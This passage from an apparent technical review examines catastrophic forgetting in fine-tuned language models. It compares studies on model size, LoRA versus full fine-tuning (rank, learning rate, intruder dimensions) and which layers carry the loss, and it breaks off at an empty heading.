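Comparing whole frontiers avoids choosing one learning rate or stopping point for every model size. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did this for Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions with many combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. They then plotted chemistry accuracy against the average score on six general tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

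The larger models started with better general scores, but the trade-off looked the same at every size. High accuracy in chemistry always came with a substantial drop on the general tests. Shenfeld and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues among the studies in which forgetting shrank with size, but Luo and colleagues reported that it grew.

This result may be compatible with the findings on image classifiers. If a larger model's frontier starts higher and falls just as steeply as a smaller model's, the larger model is still better on the old tasks at any given accuracy on the new one. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer would count that as an improvement, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues count it as no change in forgetting. The size comparison also covers only one new task and one family of models, whose sizes differ by less than a factor of five.

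Shenfeld and colleagues mainly study why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but their answer may also be relevant to whether larger models forget less. They found that forgetting tracks the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. They measured it on prompts from the new task, so computing it requires no old data. Marek and colleagues used the same quantity as a penalty, but computed it on old text.

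The most detailed experiment on the link between forgetting and KL divergence used a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could reach full accuracy with large or small changes to its predictions. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence, a measure of how much the predictions changed, accounted for 96% of the variation across training methods. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

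A further experiment gives stronger evidence than these correlations. For each digit, the researchers chose training labels that were correct and as close as possible to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning normally causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, which keeps it near its starting point.

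If the same rule holds across sizes, a larger model will forget less only when it can learn the new task with a smaller shift in its answers. In the chemistry experiment, the training answers came from another model, GPT-4o. Imitating them may have required a similar shift at every size, which would explain the unchanged trade-off, but this is a guess. The main language-model experiments used the 3-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a given KL divergence corresponds to the same amount of forgetting in a larger one. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether limited capacity or interference between representations causes the link.

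### Tests of many abilities

*CapTrack* found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting in seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Each model made one pass through 60,000 examples, half legal or medical and half general, at the same learning rate. The paper measured forgetting as the percentage change from the original model's score.

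Forgetting did depend on size for some abilities. Small and medium models lost the most in mathematics, completeness of answers and keeping to a required output format. Smaller models also lost more accuracy in citing sources. Computer code, multilingual ability and length of answers showed no clear trend with size.

A model's family often mattered more than its size. After instruction tuning on legal material, answers became 39% less verbose in Gemma models and 36% less in Llama models, but only 3% less in Qwen models. Large models could also lose much more in some areas than in others. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

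These comparisons include only two or three sizes per model family. The largest Qwen model is also a mixture of experts, which uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smallest Qwen model in the study. On the capacity view, the total number of parameters should matter. The number used per token may matter too if forgetting depends on how many weights each update disturbs, and a single parameter count cannot represent both.

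Harmon and colleagues found that size helped more consistently in models that developers had already released. Larger models forgot slightly less after continued pretraining on code or mathematics, after instruction tuning, and after reasoning training on small datasets. The last comparison included models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When instruction-tuned models received a large amount of reasoning training, no single factor explained the results, although the larger of the OpenThinker models seemed to forget less.

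Larger models have more right answers to lose, so a decline with model size in Harmon and colleagues' count of forgotten answers is more impressive than a decline in the share of right answers forgotten. But their correction for lucky guesses removes too little, and the error is larger for models with low scores. On four-option questions, a model that scores 70% before and after fine-tuning could appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the test even if its knowledge hasn't changed, while one that scores 90% both times could appear to have forgotten 2.2%. This error alone could produce a small decline with size.

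Another drawback of using released models is that their developers chose the data, learning rate and length of training, and may have chosen differently for each size. The study therefore describes what happens in practice but cannot isolate the effect of adding parameters.

### How the comparisons differ

| Study | Parameters | Further training | Measure of forgetting | Kept equal across sizes | Result as size grows |
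|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirumala and colleagues | 125 million to 13 billion | More text from the same collection | Correct predictions on one earlier batch | Training text | Less forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Text from one domain | Rise in pretraining loss | New text, rule for stopping, pretraining tokens per parameter | Less forgetting |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Five writing tasks in turn | Drop as a share of starting score | Data, passes, learning rate | More forgetting |
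| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Chemistry answers | Drop on general tests along the frontier | New-task accuracy | Same trade-off |
| *CapTrack* | 4 to 80 billion | Legal or medical instructions | Percentage change in many abilities | Data, passes, learning rate | No consistent trend |
| Harmon and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Various released recipes | Right answers that became wrong, corrected for guessing | Test questions only | Slightly less in most settings |

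Luo and colleagues' results conflict most clearly with those of the other studies, but most of that conflict disappears once the scores are corrected for guessing. After the correction, their results show no general increase in forgetting with model size, and a decrease on reading tasks.

The learning rate may explain some of the remaining differences. Bethune and colleagues used a lower rate for their two largest models and found less forgetting in them. Luo and colleagues and *CapTrack* used one rate for every size and did not find less forgetting in larger models overall. A rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one, so using the same rate for both may put the larger model at a disadvantage. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by trying many rates, and still found that the trade-off did not change with model size.

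The benefit of size also depends on which sizes are compared. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, forgetting falls steeply with size among small models and then levels off. For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a size-dependent rise in loss of 0.026 nats at 3 billion parameters and 0.008 at 14 billion. It may not hold that far beyond the models used to fit it. If it does, moving from 3 to 14 billion parameters reduces forgetting by less than 0.02 nats, which a benchmark would probably not detect.

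Yet the benchmark scores of models with 3 billion parameters or more still fall considerably. Much of that drop may therefore come from something that pretraining loss does not capture well, such as a change in how the model interprets a prompt or presents its answer. The results in *CapTrack* support this, since some of the largest changes were in the length and formatting of answers. Harmon and colleagues also traced part of the forgetting in code models to answers in the wrong form. Instruction tuning teaches habits of length and format to models of any size. Size could then protect a model's stored knowledge but not its way of answering, in which case the pretraining loss measurements and the benchmark results could both be right.

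None of the six studies can confirm this, because none reports both pretraining loss and benchmark scores for the same fine-tuned models. None of them compared larger and smaller models that started at the same performance, either. Marek and colleagues did, but most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters. It is still unknown whether size reduces forgetting in models of several billion parameters when starting performance and the amount learned are equal.

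## Low-rank adaptation compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning can start from the same pretrained model, so comparing them avoids the unequal starting points that make different model sizes hard to compare. As with comparisons between model sizes, though, one method may forget less only because it learns less.

### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

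adapted matrix = W + (α/r) × BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The factor α/r, where α is a constant the user chooses, scales the product BA. B and A together form the adapter.

A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training calculates the loss with the whole sum but changes only B and A. W has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. At rank 16, the adapter has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 0.8% as many.

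The rank limits the kinds of change an adapter can make. A reduces the input x to r numbers, each the dot product of x with one row of A, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, where A is a single row a and B a single column b, the change is

α × (a · x) × b

As in the linear associator, the update changes the output for every old input except those perpendicular to a. A rank-16 adapter leaves 4,080 perpendicular directions in which inputs are unaffected, but old inputs may also have components in the other 16. In Palit and colleagues' model, the keys of all the stored facts had one direction in common, so a single row of A pointing that way could disturb every fact at once. A low rank therefore doesn't limit how large the disturbance is or how many memories it reaches.

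Because W never changes, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. Forgetting under LoRA is therefore interference rather than erasure. The adapter changes what the model computes while it is in place, so performance on old tasks can still suffer. If a developer merges the adapter by adding BA to W and keeping only the sum, exact recovery is no longer guaranteed.

### Learning and forgetting in code and mathematics

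The best-known comparison is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B with both methods on code and on mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python programs or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used up to 16 passes through 73 million tokens of programming questions or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. They applied adapters to every attention and MLP matrix, at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

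The new-task tests were HumanEval (writing short Python programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The retained score was the average accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

| Further training | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Retained, full | Retained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
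| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the retained score of 50.9%, which is for rank 64. The new-task scores are the best each method reached, and some retained scores come from a different point in training.

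LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning after training on code. Guessing would score about 33% on average across the three retention tests. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored only 8 points above that level, while the model tuned with LoRA at rank 64 scored almost 18 points above it. The two methods retained nearly the same amount after training on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages, which caused the least forgetting of all, are mostly English sentences and so resemble the pretraining text.

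The first row of the table doesn't show whether LoRA protects old abilities, because LoRA also learned less there. To correct for this, Biderman and colleagues plotted the retained score against the new-task score for every length of training. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at any HumanEval score it reached, but it needed far more data to reach the same score. LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning scored 21.8% after 4 billion. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less.

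The pattern did not hold for mathematics. In continued pretraining, the two curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached much higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more. In instruction tuning, full fine-tuning had the slightly better trade-off. The study therefore shows an advantage for LoRA at equal learning only on code and in one model.

General restraints on training do not fully explain LoRA's advantage. Biderman and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with either weight decay or attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training. With either one, the model learned and forgot about as much as with ordinary full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less.

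### When the two methods learn equally well

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning in some of these experiments and fell behind in others. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered the loss at nearly the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

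The article gives two conditions for low-rank adaptation to learn as well as full fine-tuning. The adapters must cover all the layers, especially the MLPs, and they must have enough parameters to hold the new information. As a rough check of the second condition, the article compares Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter with an upper estimate of about 1 bit of information per token of training text.

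The same arithmetic roughly fits Biderman and colleagues' results. In Llama-2-7B, adapters on every attention and MLP matrix have about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, or 640 million at rank 256, which could hold some 1.3 billion bits. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the 73 million tokens of programming questions, which need at most about 73 million bits. It fell short on the 20 billion tokens of Python, which could need up to 15 times what the adapter can hold. But the estimate is crude. The adapter should also have had ample room for the programming questions at rank 64, yet it scored only 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes, against 49.8% at rank 256.

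Reinforcement learning requires much less capacity. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit of information (whether the answer was right), 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems yield 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and in Thinking Machines' experiments, training even a rank-1 adapter worked as well as full fine-tuning.

These experiments measured learning, not forgetting, but they affect how to interpret a low forgetting score. An adapter too small for its data will change the original model relatively little simply because it fails to learn.

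### The rank of the changes that full fine-tuning makes

One motive for LoRA was the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes. Biderman and colleagues tested it with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, from the strongest to the weakest:

matrix = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece turns an input x into σ(v · x)u. It takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along u. The u vectors are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors. The first few pieces account for a share of the matrix equal to the sum of their squared singular values divided by the sum for all pieces. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 9/11, or 82%.

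Biderman and colleagues decomposed the change in a model's weights from continued pretraining on code into rank-one components. At 250 million tokens, the earliest point they examined, the number of components needed to account for 90% of the change was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. The number rose with further training and was higher in the MLPs than in attention.

*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports something similar for a model with 3 billion parameters that learned multi-step travel procedures. The effective rank of the changes, a measure of how many pieces contribute substantially, averaged 888 across 252 weight matrices. The strongest 128 pieces accounted for only 42.5% of the squared size of the changes. LoRA learned the procedures less well than full fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that LoRA lacks the dimensions to learn them. But success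 ratings on the travel task fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose, and a higher rank should have helped if a lack of dimensions were the main problem.

A high-rank change need not be useful. Biderman and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a change whose components have a similar spread of strengths, and they caution that learning the new task may require a much lower rank than reproducing the fine-tuned weights. LoRA's success at rank 256 in instruction tuning on code supports this. Full fine-tuning may therefore make many small changes that contribute little to the new task but disturb old knowledge, which would explain why LoRA forgot less in that setting at equal accuracy. One could test this conjecture by removing the weaker components from a full update and measuring performance on the old and new tasks.

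### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the complete weight matrices before and after training, including checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues had released. They looked for strong directions with no counterpart in the original model:

- They took the ten strongest pieces of each fine-tuned matrix.
- For each piece, they found the highest cosine similarity between its u vector and any u vector of the original matrix.
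- If even the highest similarity was below a set threshold, they counted the piece as an intruder dimension.

The original matrix's directions already span the space, so an intruder cannot be perpendicular to all of them. It is a mixture of many of them, so its cosine with each can be small. For example, an even mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/64, about 0.016, with each.

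In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruders (strong new directions in the weights) at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 also had none. Full fine-tuning seems to adjust existing directions slightly, whereas low-rank training concentrates its change in a few strong new ones.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested how this affects forgetting. Much of the work used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that learned to fill in missing words. On each of six classification tasks, models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, but the LoRA models lost less of their ability to predict pretraining text. This is better evidence for LoRA than most of Biderman and colleagues' comparisons, because the two methods did equally well on the new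 tasks.

In the same model, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was large. This happened at rank 8 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. Accuracy on the new task was not significantly related to the number of intruders or to forgetting, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not notice the extra forgetting.

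Setting α to 8 at every rank gave the same accuracy as setting it to twice the rank, but produced more intruders and worse forgetting. At rank 256, the scaling factor is 1/32 with the first setting and 2 with the second. A smaller scaling factor does not protect against forgetting, since training can compensate with larger values in B and A.

A high learning rate could cause intruders and forgetting separately, without one causing the other. To find out, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each fine-tuned matrix and changed only its strength:

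edited matrix = fine-tuned matrix + (λ − 1) × σuvᵀ

Scaling an intruder by λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and scaling it by λ = 0 removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognize duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 also reduced forgetting by a third, with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

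The edits show that intruders cause some of the forgetting, but not that it is "vastly localized" to them, as the paper puts it, because two thirds of the forgetting remained in these examples. The control could also be stronger. Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened original directions of similar strength, which increased forgetting, but this was expected because those directions belong to the old model. A stricter control would shrink an equally large part of the LoRA update that is not an intruder. Palit and colleagues came closer to this in OLMo by comparing removing the strongest direction of each update with removing a random change of the same size. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a few strong directions cause much of the forgetting, and that developers could weaken them after training.

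Intruders can also accumulate, as each new task adds its own. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on the first task, but LoRA then lost accuracy on earlier tasks much faster, and fastest at the lowest ranks. LoRA can therefore protect what a model learned in pretraining and still be a worse choice than full fine-tuning for a series of tasks. Keeping a separate adapter for each task would avoid the problem, provided the right one is used for each request.

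### Rank and the amount learned

If low rank itself protected old knowledge, lower-rank adapters would forget less than higher-rank ones that had learned equally well. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat at six ranks from 8 to 256 on two datasets. One was OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers, and the other was a set of 100 news articles published after the model's training. The paper measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text.

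Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = s − c × new-task loss

The constant c was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so when the loss on the instructions falls by 0.1, forgetting rises by about 0.17. With all the ranks taken together, the line accounted for 94.5% of the variance in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news. At a given loss on the new data, forgetting was about the same with a rank-8 adapter as with a rank-256 one.

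Kalajdzievski also related forgetting to P, the number of trained parameters, and N, the number of training steps. For the instructions, the fitted law is approximately

forgetting = S − K × [(a/P)^0.035 + (b/N)^0.147]^7.7

where S, K, a and b are constants. More parameters or more steps make the bracket smaller and so increase forgetting, though each doubling adds less than the one before. P is proportional to the rank, so a higher rank does mean more forgetting after the same number of steps. The straight line suggests why: the higher-rank adapter has also learned more by then.

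Kalajdzievski concludes from this that a developer cannot avoid forgetting by stopping early or by training fewer parameters. The runs, which differed in rank and length, reasonably support that conclusion, but the study did not explore different learning rates, which later work found to matter a great deal. The fitted line also tended to underestimate forgetting when Kalajdzievski applied it to much larger or smaller numbers of parameters and to other fine-tuning methods. The results are therefore compatible with Biderman and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning on code causes more forgetting than LoRA at equal accuracy.

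The measure also counts any departure from the original model's predictions, including improvements. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions. Some of the changed answers must have been improvements. Other changes were unwelcome, even at rank 8, the lowest. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, while the rank-8 model refused 24 after training on the news and 16 after training on the instructions.

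*How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRA at several ranks on reasoning and factual recall. LoRA was competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better, especially on reasoning at particular ranks. The pattern of forgetting depended on the task.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Full fine-tuning can also cause little forgetting if its steps are small. Prashant and colleagues proved an upper bound on the forgetting from one step. The bound's main term depends on the learning rate and the square root of the new-task loss, but not on the rank of the update. Their method, FINCH, holds that term steady by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so the rate doubles when the loss falls from 4 to 1. The practical version averages the loss over recent steps and caps the learning rate.

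They compared FINCH with LoRA and with full fine-tuning under an ordinary learning-rate schedule. The three tasks were learning facts about invented authors, answering chemistry questions, and writing in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. Each cell below gives the new-task score, followed by the average change, in points, on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. The Galician score is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the original's, adjusted for ties.

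| Task and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning with FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5%, −9.6 | 82.3%, −7.4 | 83.3%, +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3%, −9.0 | 82.0%, −5.3 | 84.3%, −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5%, −10.9 | 51.7%, −2.1 | 65.0%, −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8%, −9.6 | 53.3%, −2.1 | 56.7%, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0%, −14.3 | 90.5%, −13.4 | 90.0%, −2.4 |
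| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0%, −8.5 | 97.0%, −6.1 | 98.5%, −0.5 |

LoRA forgot less than ordinary full fine-tuning in all six cases, losing 6.1 points on average compared with 10.3. Part of that gap arose because LoRA also learned less, most clearly on chemistry with Qwen3-4B, where it scored nearly 11 points lower on the new task. Full fine-tuning with FINCH, which changes the learning-rate schedule instead of restricting the rank, lost only 0.7 points on average and learned as well as it did without FINCH.

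LoRA caused some large losses that don't show in the averages. After training on Galician, Qwen3-4B fell by 45.6 points on IFEval with LoRA and by 25.1 with full fine-tuning. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on two of the three tasks.

LoRA might have forgotten less if Prashant and colleagues had also tried lower learning rates, given what Shuttleworth and colleagues found about high ones. They tried 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 for LoRA and kept the checkpoint with the best new-task performance. Biderman and colleagues recommend rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005, so three of the four were above that range.

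Small steps also help without FINCH. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller fixed learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while performance in the new domain stayed comparable. They also tested LoRA, averaging the old and new weights, and their own method, TALR, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. TALR gave the best balance between general abilities and performance in the new domain, though no method removed the trade-off completely.

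Prashant and colleagues got worse results from both remedies when the task was to learn new facts. On facts about invented authors, TALR brought Qwen3-4B to only 62.5%, and a small fixed learning rate did little better. The results probably conflict because the tasks differ. An invented author's name is improbable by design, so a method that gives less weight to improbable tokens also gives less weight to what the model has to learn. A domain that draws mostly on existing knowledge can be learned with small changes.

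Neither the rank of the weight change nor its size, measured as the distance between the old and new weights, seems to determine how much a model forgets. Prashant and colleagues also tried penalizing that distance, but it barely helped. The average drop was 9.9 points against 10.3, although they tested only one strength of penalty. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting follows the change in a model's predictions more closely than the change in its weights. A low rank or a low learning rate can keep the predictions close to the original, but neither always does. The evidence for the learning rate is stronger, because changing it reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning with no limit on rank, whereas LoRA's protection disappeared when its learning rate was too high.

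### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning needs a separate search over learning rates and batch sizes for each method. In Thinking Machines' experiments on 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a small model, but they used the same low learning rate for every method. Large batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step) also sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank.

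The right value of α is less clear. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, an α of 512 worked much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used 32 throughout and could not improve on it. Since α and the learning rate have partly the same effect, a comparison should vary both.

A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning depends as much on how researchers choose among the trained models as on the search that produced them. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. The setting with the best new-task score caused severe forgetting. Using a lower learning rate and a smaller batch lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but raised the score on general abilities by 9.27 points. Researchers who compare the methods at their best new-task scores could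 therefore credit LoRA with a 9-point advantage on general abilities that full fine-tuning would also have had at a slightly different setting.

Joshi and colleagues propose two better rules for selecting a model. One picks the model with the highest sum of its gain on the new task and its change on old tasks. This weights a point on the new task the same as a point on the old ones, which may not suit every use. The other picks the model that learns most without exceeding a set limit on forgetting. Researchers should apply either rule to validation questions and report the result on separate test questions, so that lucky validation scores are not mistaken for retention. Plotting the whole forgetting frontier for each method avoids the need for either rule.

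Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning also depend on how the amount of training is chosen. After training on equal numbers of tokens, LoRA had often learned less of the new task, which favours it on retention. At equal new-task performance, it had sometimes seen five times as much data as full fine-tuning. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the one at equal new-task performance shows whether LoRA protects old knowledge for a given amount of learning. That comparison requires an adapter with enough capacity to reach the common level of performance.

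Full fine-tuning changes the input and output embeddings, which LoRA normally leaves frozen, so LoRA might forget less because of which weights it changes rather than because its updates are low-rank. An experiment could separate these explanations by fully fine-tuning only the matrices that LoRA would adapt, or by giving LoRA a trainable output matrix.

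## Which layers carry the loss

Where forgetting happens in a model determines whether LoRA's protection comes from its low rank or from the weights it leaves unchanged. Early work on image classifiers pointed to the layers nearest the output, but later studies have pointed to the bottom layers, attention, the MLPs and the output embeddings.

### Deeper layers in image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu studied image classifiers with no pretraining, which learned one set of classes and then another. They tested the layers in three ways:

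- After the first task, they froze the layers nearest the input and trained only the rest on the second task. Accuracy on the second task barely changed, so the network could reuse its early features.
- They compared each layer's activations for the same first-task images before and after the second task. The early layers responded much as before, while the deeper ones changed a great deal.
- After the second task, they returned some layers to their earlier weights. Restoring the deepest layers raised first-task accuracy much more than restoring the same number of early layers did.

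Replay kept the deep layers more stable, and the two tasks then used more separate directions there. Two methods that penalize changes to important weights also stabilized the deep layers, but led the tasks to share directions.

Without such protection, the old images' activations in the deepest layers ended up mostly along the directions the network used for the new images. The researchers call this erasure, but another of their experiments suggests much of the information survived. After each network had forgotten the first task, they trained a linear classifier on the activations from all its layers.

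| Network | First-task accuracy before the second task | After it | Linear classifier on the later network | Linear classifier on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

The linear classifier recovered 83% to 96% of the lost accuracy, and it drew more on the early layers than a similar classifier trained before the second task. These figures probably overstate how much of the first task survived, because the classifier learned from labelled first-task images and training on the second task may have produced features that help with the first. A network trained only on the second task would have been a better control than an untrained one.

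### Change, damage and storage

The location of forgetting can mean where the weights or activations change most (the site of change), where preventing change would have prevented forgetting (the site of damage), or where the model stores the knowledge (the site of storage).

Measuring how much a layer's weights changed can give a different answer about its role in forgetting than restoring those weights and testing the network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u = 2 in an early layer and by v = 3 in a later one, so an input of 1 gives the correct output, 6. If further training changes the weights to u = 3 and v = 2, both have changed a lot, but the output is still 6. Restoring u alone would introduce an error by lowering the output to 4.

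Now suppose training changes the weights to u = 3 and v = 4. The output is 12, an error of 6. Freezing v at 3 would have given an output of 9, preventing 50% of the error. Freezing u at 2 would have given an output of 8, preventing 67%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be each weight's share of the error. Neither weight stored the correct factor of 6 on its own.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, blame the conflicting reports about language models mainly on measures of change, such as how far the weights move. These measures can't be the whole explanation, because some of the conflicting studies also froze parts of the model. *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes freezing one part of a translation model while training the rest, and then the reverse, and Zheng and colleagues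 froze the bottom layers of language models. The studies also differ in their models, their new data and the weights they trained, any of which could change where the damage occurs.

### Output embeddings after training on Korean

To test for damage directly, Han and colleagues trained six pretrained models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code, and learning as the fall in loss on Korean. They then repeated the training, freezing one group of weights at a time, and recorded how much less the model forgot.

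One study grouped weights by their typical gradient size and by their location: the input embeddings, the output embeddings, or the layers between them (the body). The output weights with the smallest gradients belong mostly to tokens that seldom or never appear in the Korean training text. Freezing these weights reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five of the six models without reducing learning. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, was the exception because its training collapsed.

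Each cell below gives the reduction in forgetting, followed by the change in learning.

| Model | Output embeddings with the smallest gradients | An equal number of body weights | Body weights with the largest gradients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4%, +5.2% | 11.2%, +7.5% | 56.3%, −40.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7%, +2.0% | 0.4%, +0.2% | 43.8%, −23.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0%, +0.1% | 2.9%, −0.4% | 57.0%, −13.5% |
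| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3%, +1.6% | 4.4%, −0.4% | 25.5%, −1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0%, +4.4% | 12.3%, −9.4% | 26.8%, −36.3% |

Freezing the input embeddings with the smallest gradients changed forgetting by at most 1.5%. The effect is therefore specific to the output side, and the number of frozen weights does not explain it.

In three of the five models, freezing the most active body weights reduced forgetting more than freezing the output embeddings did (last column of the table). Some of that reduction came from learning less Korean, but TinyLlama forgot 57% less while learning only 13.5% less. Changes to the body weights therefore also cause forgetting, so the table doesn't support Han and colleagues' further claim that forgetting "lives" in the output embeddings. The output embeddings stand out because the model could still learn Korean with them frozen.

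Where the damage occurs also depends on the new data. Han and colleagues instruction-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers, and on KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. With Alpaca, freezing the MLPs reduced forgetting by 28% to 45% but also reduced learning by 4% to 15%. Freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3% in the two Pythia models. It reduced forgetting by 11.6% in Qwen, but Qwen uses one table for both input and output embeddings, so freezing the output embeddings also freezes the input embeddings.

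Slowing updates only to output weights that had small gradients reduced forgetting by 30% to 43% with KoAlpaca and by 6% to 15% with Alpaca. But freezing the whole output matrix slightly increased forgetting in the Pythia models. Han and colleagues suggest that the rows for common tokens normally adjust in ways that protect old abilities, and that freezing the whole matrix blocks those adjustments too.

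Freezing attention during KoAlpaca training reduced forgetting by 42.7% in Pythia-410M and 30.2% in Pythia-1.4B, with almost no loss of learning. This result is unexplained. Attention might be a separate site of damage. It also affects every later layer, so freezing it might indirectly reduce the movement of the output embeddings. The experiment had no control that froze an equal number of weights elsewhere.

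### A forecast from token counts

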